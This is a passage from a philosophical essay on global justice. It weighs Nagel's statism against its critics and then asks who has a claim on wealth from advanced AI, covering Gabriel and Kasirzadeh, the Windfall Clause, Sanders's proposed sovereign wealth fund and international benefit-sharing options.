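That reply makes it harder for Nagel to defend what he says about borders. Nagel writes of foreigners subject to immigration laws, "Since no acceptance is demanded of them, no justification is required." Valentini (2011), in *Coercion and (Global) Justice*, answers that a highwayman who demands your money or your life doesn't claim to act in your name, but still has to justify what he does. Nagel does say that immigration policies must respect human rights, and that turning people away can violate those rights in extreme cases, as the special rules on asylum recognise. But he needs some reason for thinking that foreigners can demand nothing more, other than the fact that the state doesn't claim authority over them.

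Borders are also a problem for Blake, because states routinely use force to keep foreigners out. Blake replies that different kinds of coercion need different justifications. Abizadeh asks what the relevant difference could be. Migrants sell everything they own and risk death to cross a border, so border controls affect people's lives profoundly, as domestic coercion does. If the difference is that the state coerces its own citizens through a system of law, then it would owe foreigners less because it treated them lawlessly. If the difference is that domestic law regulates how people work, trade and own things, border controls do this too, by deciding who can work where.

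Abizadeh is right that states coerce outsiders and need to justify it, but it is less clear that the justification has to involve equality. He accepts for the sake of argument Blake's principle that ongoing state coercion requires concern for people's relative shares, but a statist could deny that the principle applies to borders. Suppose Canada refuses a visa to a nurse from Manila. It owes her a reason for keeping her out, but that is different from a reason why she should earn less than a Canadian nurse, and Canada doesn't write the tax and property laws she lives under. Still, if she earns less mainly because she can't work in Canada, a justification that ignored the difference in pay would be incomplete.

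### The World Trade Organization

The fourth premise is that no institution outside the state has the relevant kind of authority. Nagel recognises that many international rules govern property, loans, patents, investment and tariffs. But he thinks that the institutions behind them fall well short of being states, and that economic interaction by itself doesn't create duties of equality.

In *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?* ("No justice outside the state?"), Cohen and Sabel (2006) distinguish two versions of statism. Weak statism holds that duties of equality arise only within a state. Strong statism, which they attribute to Nagel, holds that all duties beyond humanitarian ones do. They reject the strong version, using the World Trade Organization (WTO) as one of their main examples. A government can leave the WTO in theory, but it can't realistically refuse the rules under which most of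 the world trades. Cohen and Sabel think this creates duties that go beyond humanitarian aid but fall short of equality, such as a duty to take account of the interests of everyone the rules affect.

Nagel could reply that governments created the WTO and joined it voluntarily. But he says that an institution people can't avoid joining must meet a higher standard, and he counts the state as such an institution even though some people can emigrate. If the difficulty of emigrating makes citizenship involuntary, the difficulty of leaving the WTO should make membership involuntary too. The WTO's scope is still much narrower, since it makes rules about trade, mainly for governments, while a state regulates almost every part of its citizens' lives. That is a good reason to think that WTO members owe each other less than fellow citizens do, but not that they owe each other only humanitarian aid.

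Walton goes further and argues that the WTO has the kind of authority that triggers duties of justice. He points out that "authority" could mean several things in Nagel's argument. If it means power that citizens have authorised, many states don't have it. If it means claiming a right to rule, a tyrant can avoid duties of justice by not making the claim. If it means enforcing rules that people have no choice but to live under, Walton thinks the WTO has it too. The European Union is an even harder case for Nagel. In a comment on *Nagel's Atlas*, a 2005 blog post by Harry about Julius's paper, James Wimberley observes that EU law gives him a right to live in Spain and binds the Spanish courts and parliament, although the EU is not a state.

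Another commenter, Chris Bertram, finds it silly that on Nagel's view global justice would not apply at all until a world state existed, and would then immediately apply in full. Bertram thinks Julius has shown an alternative, in which duties grow gradually as people cooperate more across borders. A statist could answer that some moral differences are sharp, and that citizenship involves more than having many trading partners. But the EU shows that political authority can come in degrees, so the duties that authority creates probably do too.

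### Coercion without a coercer

Valentini keeps the connection between justice and coercion but denies that only states can coerce in the relevant way. She calls coercion interactional when a person or organised group foreseeably and avoidably places non-trivial restrictions on someone else's freedom, and systemic when a system of rules has this effect, even if nobody is in charge of it. She gives the example of a society in which the law doesn't discriminate but widespread prejudice keeps black people out of good schools and jobs. This arrangement is clearly unjust even though no government imposed it, and people need a state to correct it. On her view, Nagel and Blake treat state coercion as the only thing that gives rise to the problem of justice, although it is often part of the remedy.

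Valentini finds systemic coercion in the world economy too. Farm subsidies in Europe and the United States damage the livelihoods of farmers in poor countries. Governments compete for investment by cutting taxes, which leaves them less able to secure justice at home. The International Monetary Fund's loan conditions limit how countries can manage their economies. She therefore wants principles of non-interference to govern how states treat each other, as statists do, and principles of economic justice to govern the rules they share. The latter would give countries roughly equal opportunities and bargaining power, which goes much further than humanitarian aid.

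Her account also answers the argument about responsibility that Miklosi finds in Nagel. In a slave society, people who own no slaves share responsibility for slavery if they help to sustain it by following its rules. People who sustain an unfair system of trade could share responsibility for it in the same way, even if they don't belong to a single organised group. Miklosi rejects the claim that inequality is unjust only if someone is responsible for it. Even if the claim were true, he argues, Nagel's own account of authority should lead us to judge the system of states as a whole, not each state separately.

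The weakness of Valentini's account is that almost any important set of rules counts as coercive. By her definition, rules are coercive if some people would have more freedom under a relevant alternative, and she accepts that a democracy therefore coerces a would-be dictator. She replies that a coercive system needs a justification but isn't necessarily unjust. That is a fair reply, but it means that showing people live under coercive rules isn't enough to establish how much they owe each other.

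### Which premises survive

The argument from sovereignty works as an account of what people need to achieve justice, but it doesn't show that they have no claims before a sovereign exists. In the argument from equality, the first premise is true, and a state's power over its members is a good reason for them to treat each other as equals. The second premise describes legitimate government well, but it can't explain why rulers would owe less to people they coerce without claiming authority. The fourth premise may be true if it refers only to institutions as powerful as states, but the WTO and the EU show that people in different states can be subject to shared rules they can't easily escape.

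This makes weak statism much more defensible than strong statism. Fellow citizens may owe each other a kind of equality that they don't owe to foreigners, while people in different countries who live under shared rules owe each other more than humanitarian aid. Caney would still object that claims of justice don't depend on shared rules at all. Nagel replies that equality matters only within certain relationships, but he offers this as the more plausible view and does not claim to have proved it.

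## Who has a claim on wealth made by AI

The philosophers discussed so far wrote mainly about trade, natural resources and the power of states. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) asks who is entitled to the benefits of new technology, with advanced AI as its main example. It begins with two earlier inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. The family kept the forceps secret for more than three generations to protect its business. In 1959 Volvo developed the three-point seat belt and let other carmakers use the design without paying royalties. The belt has since saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

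Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think people often have a claim to the kind of sharing for which most would call Volvo generous. They argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from any technology that is transformative and could do enormous good. An opportunity to benefit isn't enough, because people must actually receive goods, services or money. Inventors may deserve more than others, but they have no right to keep all the benefits.

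Both authors work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to share, though they write in their own names. They leave open how a company should meet the claim and allow that selling a product widely at affordable prices may sometimes be enough. A company would accept that much more easily than giving up part of its profits. But the authors doubt that markets alone would be enough for advanced AI.

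### Five grounds for a universal claim

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments, the first of which is based on human rights. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) includes a right to share in the benefits of science, but their argument relies on more basic claims to food, health, shelter and education. If a technology is necessary to meet those claims, or is the best feasible way to do so, people have a claim to the technology too. States have the first duty to provide it. If they fail, the duty may pass to whoever is able to help, including technology companies. The main objection is that this may not support a claim to technology in general, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit that most uses of AI are not yet necessary for anyone's rights. The argument also covers only people whose rights are unmet, and their claim ends once those rights are met.

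Nagel could accept most of this. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote his remark that we owe "some minimal concern" to people threatened with starvation or easily preventable disease. But they think the cap can rise, because what counts as a minimally decent life depends on the technology of the time. If AI made excellent teaching and medical diagnosis very cheap, everyone might gain a right to them. Nagel's minimum is about extreme threats, and his premises don't require it to rise as rich countries get richer.

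Their argument from beneficence, the duty to do good for others, covers any benefit AI might bring. It rests only on the principle that if we can achieve something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice, we ought to do it. The obvious objection is that advanced AI is very expensive to build. They reply that the expense is small compared with what the world could gain, although some philosophers think the absolute size of the giver's sacrifice matters too.

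They say that claims of beneficence have no cap, but such claims must weaken as people get richer. Another $60 matters a great deal to someone living on $3 a day, while a dentist in Oslo would barely notice it. Beneficence also may not give anyone a claim at all, since a person can have a duty to give to charity without any particular charity being entitled to the money. Nagel could accept the duty where people are in severe need. Beyond that, he could admire a company for sharing its profits but would deny that foreigners had a general claim to them.

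He would have to reject the argument from circumstances of birth. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as a child born in a high-income country. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think it is unfair for people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, and that those who control AI should use it to make people's chances more equal. The argument applies to everyone born into worse circumstances, however the inequality arose, and it doesn't stop at meeting basic needs. Critics object that bad luck can be unfair without anyone having a duty to correct it. Nagel made a similar reply to Pogge, that arbitrariness alone doesn't make an inequality unjust. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that unfairness is still a strong reason to act, and that justice can have other grounds.

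One of those grounds is the shared stock of knowledge. AI developers draw on centuries of mathematics and on publicly funded research, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that people who take from this stock should give something back, and that those who contribute today, such as miners, teachers and taxpayers, should get a fair return. Robert Nozick argued that people who passively receive a public benefit don't have to pay for it, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies actively use public knowledge, on an industrial scale, to make commercial products.

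Whether everyone contributes is a harder question. They raise the cases of farmers, young children and people on remote islands, and answer that nobody can trace individual contributions, so the best practical approach is to ensure that everyone benefits. That is a sensible way to run a scheme, but it doesn't show that a child on a remote island has contributed anything. They also mention the view that humanity owns the earth's natural resources in common. If so, the child may be owed a return on the minerals used to build AI, much as Beitz's argument about resources would suggest.

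A claim based on contribution doesn't depend on need, but the size of the contribution may limit it. Suppose a developer trains a model on millions of texts, including essays by a retired teacher in Nairobi. The teacher may be owed something even if she is comfortably off, but it might be only a few dollars. Nagel could say that buying from foreigners, or learning from them, doesn't create duties of equality. Sangiovanni would find such claims harder to answer, because his version of statism bases those duties on the collective goods that citizens sustain, and people in many countries sustain scientific knowledge. He would have to explain why security and property create duties of equality but knowledge doesn't. He might answer that nobody could earn or keep an income without security and property.

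The last argument concerns global economic institutions. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh hold that the world economy must meet standards of justice because it involves large-scale cooperation, coercive rules and effects that people can't avoid. They think it fails even undemanding standards, since about 650 million people go hungry. AI companies benefit from this economy and have unusual power to improve people's lives, so they share the duty to make it just. The claim belongs to people who suffer injustice under this economy. Their claim has no cap under a principle like Beitz's, but if justice requires only that everyone has enough, it ends once everyone does.

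The main objection to the argument, which Nagel would make, is that the world economy doesn't have to meet such standards. A weak statist, who thinks global rules create duties that fall short of equality, could accept a modest version of the argument. But even if the rules of trade are unjust, the most direct remedy is to change them. It also isn't obvious why an AI company should pay more than an equally profitable supermarket chain. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's best answer is that access to new technology has a large effect on which countries prosper.

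The five arguments make a strong case for helping people in severe need, and even Nagel accepts part of it. They are less convincing as reasons to give everyone a share. The dentist in Oslo has secure rights, was lucky in her birthplace and has benefited from the world economy, and a little more money would hardly help her. Only the argument about knowledge clearly gives her a claim on an American company's profits, and that claim may be small.

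### The Windfall Clause as a gift or a debt

Under the Windfall Clause, AI firms would promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits, and the money could go to people in every country. O'Keefe and colleagues argued in their 2019 paper that sharing the money this widely could reduce hostile competition between countries for the benefits of AI, and that it would do more good in poorer places. The 2020 report by O'Keefe and colleagues adds that national taxes mostly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them. The most profitable AI firms will probably be in countries that are already rich, and many other countries will have no way to tax them.

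This is one reason they sometimes prefer the Clause to a tax. Another is that persuading a few firms is easier than winning political majorities for a tax that benefits foreigners. They would let a well-designed and broadly legitimate global tax replace the Clause, but not a poorly designed national one.

None of these reasons depends on a theory of distributive justice, although the 2020 report touches on justice in places. It mentions that many philosophers consider extreme inequality bad in itself, and that the public has subsidised AI research and might appropriately recoup some of its investment. It also says that the fruits of such a powerful technology "ought to be shared widely", but it doesn't argue that foreigners are already entitled to part of the profits.

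A statist can therefore welcome the Clause, since Nagel's view is compatible with generosity and the money would help meet the humanitarian duty he accepts. A firm that signed would have to pay because it had made a binding promise. On a statist view, a firm could refuse to sign without treating foreigners unjustly, though it might still have a humanitarian duty to help those in severe need.

But a statist might worry about the effect on fellow citizens. If the United States taxed profits at 21% and let a firm deduct the whole $488 billion payment in the report's example, the government would collect about $100 billion less. If Americans have claims of equality on each other that foreigners don't have on them, that is a serious loss to them. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a government could tax the windfall without allowing the deduction.

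A cosmopolitan may object that the Clause treats a debt as a gift. Each firm decides whether to sign, and O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that firms might have some influence over how the money is spent. They expect signatories to gain goodwill from customers, recruit staff more cheaply and face less risk of hostile regulation. These are good incentives to sign, but someone repaying a loan doesn't usually choose how the lender spends the money or expect much gratitude for it.

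The distinction would also affect spending. The report cites findings by the charity evaluator GiveWell that some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, do more good per dollar than cash grants. Someone who sees the windfall as humanitarian aid has a strong reason to fund those programmes first. But if each person has a right to an equal share, spending everything on malaria would mean using some people's money to help others. Cosmopolitans who accept the difference principle could still support that spending, because the principle doesn't require equal shares.

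### National funds

The proposals US politicians and companies made in 2026 would benefit a much smaller group. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund, a state-run fund that would give "every citizen" a stake in the growth from AI. In early July, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported that the company was in early talks about a public ownership deal. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes the offer as a donation of 1% to 5% of the company's equity, which would start the fund without using taxpayers' money.

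Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would go much further. According to Roll Call, AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax in shares, giving the federal government a 50% stake in the leading ones. The fund could not sell the shares. Each year, Congress could spend 5% of their average market value on dividends for taxpayers and on needs such as education, health care and housing. Sanders estimated that the first dividends would be about $1,000 per person a year. When he released the text in June, the bill had no number yet and was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. President Trump had also expressed interest in giving the public a stake in AI companies.

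Paying about 340 million US residents $1,000 each would cost $340 billion a year. If that is 5% of the fund's value, the fund must hold $6.8 trillion in shares, so the companies must be worth about $13.6 trillion, even if none of the money goes to schools or housing. The cash would have to come from dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many of the companies were not yet profitable. OpenAI's offer is much smaller. If the company were worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion, and paying out 5% of that each year would give each US resident about $7.

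The same $340 billion would provide about $40 a year for everyone in the world, or $425 for each person in extreme poverty. A cosmopolitan would ask why Americans should receive all of it, and the answer depends on what gives them a claim to it.

Statists think Americans have a special claim because they must live under the law that defines and enforces the companies' property rights. Nagel's argument explains why a wealth fund could be for citizens only, though it doesn't require a fund, since ordinary taxes might do as well. Public spending on research also favours Americans, at least for the research that US taxpayers paid for.

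Other grounds for a claim also apply to people abroad. Hale's *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us* (2026) takes its title from Sanders's words about the plan. If the complaint is that companies built AI from other people's writing and data without paying, it applies to the retired teacher in Nairobi as well as to a novelist in Vermont. If the reason for a fund is that AI will put people out of work, foreigners may lose their jobs too. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that AI could make it harder for poor countries to grow richer as many others did, by offering cheap labour.

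Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reject any exclusive claim to benefit, so their conclusion would also count against a national fund if the fund were the only way of sharing the gains. This is an inference, since they don't discuss these proposals. They could accept a fund for Americans alongside something substantial for everyone else.

Sanders also wants the public to have control. His fund would hold voting shares, and a seven-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, could oppose decisions that threatened widespread job losses. Foreigners would have no vote, even on decisions that affected them. A global version is at least conceivable. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues discussed a proposed "Sovereign Automation Fund" that would buy shares in AI companies and could give everyone in the world dividends and voting rights. They thought that buying meaningful stakes would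 be extremely expensive and that company directors would resist.

### Sharing AI between countries

A global fund is only one way to share the gains abroad. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) describe three ways in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*: sharing the resources needed to develop AI, access to finished systems, and profits. They don't choose between theories of justice, but different theories support different options.

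Resources include computing power, data, technical skills and knowledge of how to train models. They could help a country build and govern its own technology, which fits Rawls's duty of assistance better than sending everyone a cheque. But they are most useful in combination, since powerful chips won't help much in a country that lacks reliable electricity or people who know how to use them. Spreading the means to build advanced AI also makes misuse more likely, which would be a reason to share something else even if everyone had an equal claim to the benefits.

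Access could come through free models, subsidies or lower prices in poor countries. In January 2025 ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription was at least a fifth of the average annual income per person in low-income countries. Dennis and colleagues note that prices for using AI models have been falling quickly, so markets may spread many of the benefits without a special scheme. That might satisfy a capped claim to the AI services people need for a decent life, but it wouldn't satisfy a claim to a fair share of the wealth, because a few shareholders could own most of the new wealth even if everyone had a good AI doctor.

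Sharing profits addresses that directly, and recipients can spend the money on whatever they need most. Companies could distribute the profits themselves, as under the Windfall Clause, or governments could tax AI profits and increase foreign aid. A group of governments could also buy shares in AI companies and share the dividends internationally. Past experience with aid isn't encouraging, since only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

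Governments may have their own reasons for sharing AI's gains. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a leading AI state could offer benefits to countries that follow its safety rules, or use those benefits to strengthen alliances. Nagel's view allows this bargaining if the state respects human rights and meets its humanitarian duties. On a cosmopolitan view, a country that demands political support in return for sharing the gains is putting a condition on something it already owes people. It could still withhold a system because it is dangerous, but it would then have to provide the benefits in another form.

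### The positions compared

The six positions below come from works that don't discuss AI, so the last column is an inference from their arguments. The entry for Beitz uses his revised view, and the one for Pogge uses his 2002 argument about harm. Pogge's earlier argument about birthplace would put him much closer to Beitz.

| Position | Who is owed | Why | Where the claim stops | What follows for AI wealth (inference) |
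|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beitz | Everyone, above all the world's worst-off | People are free and equal, and there are global institutions to which principles of justice can apply | No fixed cutoff | Arrangements for sharing AI wealth should do as much as possible for the world's worst-off |
| Pogge | People whom global rules keep in severe poverty | Rich countries help to impose those rules | When the rules no longer keep people in severe poverty | Rich countries must reform any patent, trade or tax rules that let AI deepen poverty |
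| Caney | Every human being | Belonging to one country or economy doesn't entitle anyone to more | No fixed cutoff; probably equal opportunities | People have a claim even if their country played no part in building AI |
| Rawls | Burdened societies, which lack the means to run decent institutions | Well-ordered peoples have a duty to help them | When their institutions work | AI wealth should help to build institutions, but foreigners have no claim to a permanent dividend |
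| Nagel | Fellow citizens, as a matter of equality; anyone in severe need, as a humanitarian duty | The state coerces citizens in their own name; severe need calls for help anywhere | No fixed cutoff for citizens; a minimum standard of living for foreigners | A fund for citizens only is acceptable if rich countries also do their part to relieve severe need abroad |
| Cohen and Sabel | Everyone subject to global rules | Countries can't realistically refuse those rules | Somewhere between humanitarian aid and equality | Global bodies that make rules for AI must take account of everyone affected, but needn't give everyone equal shares |
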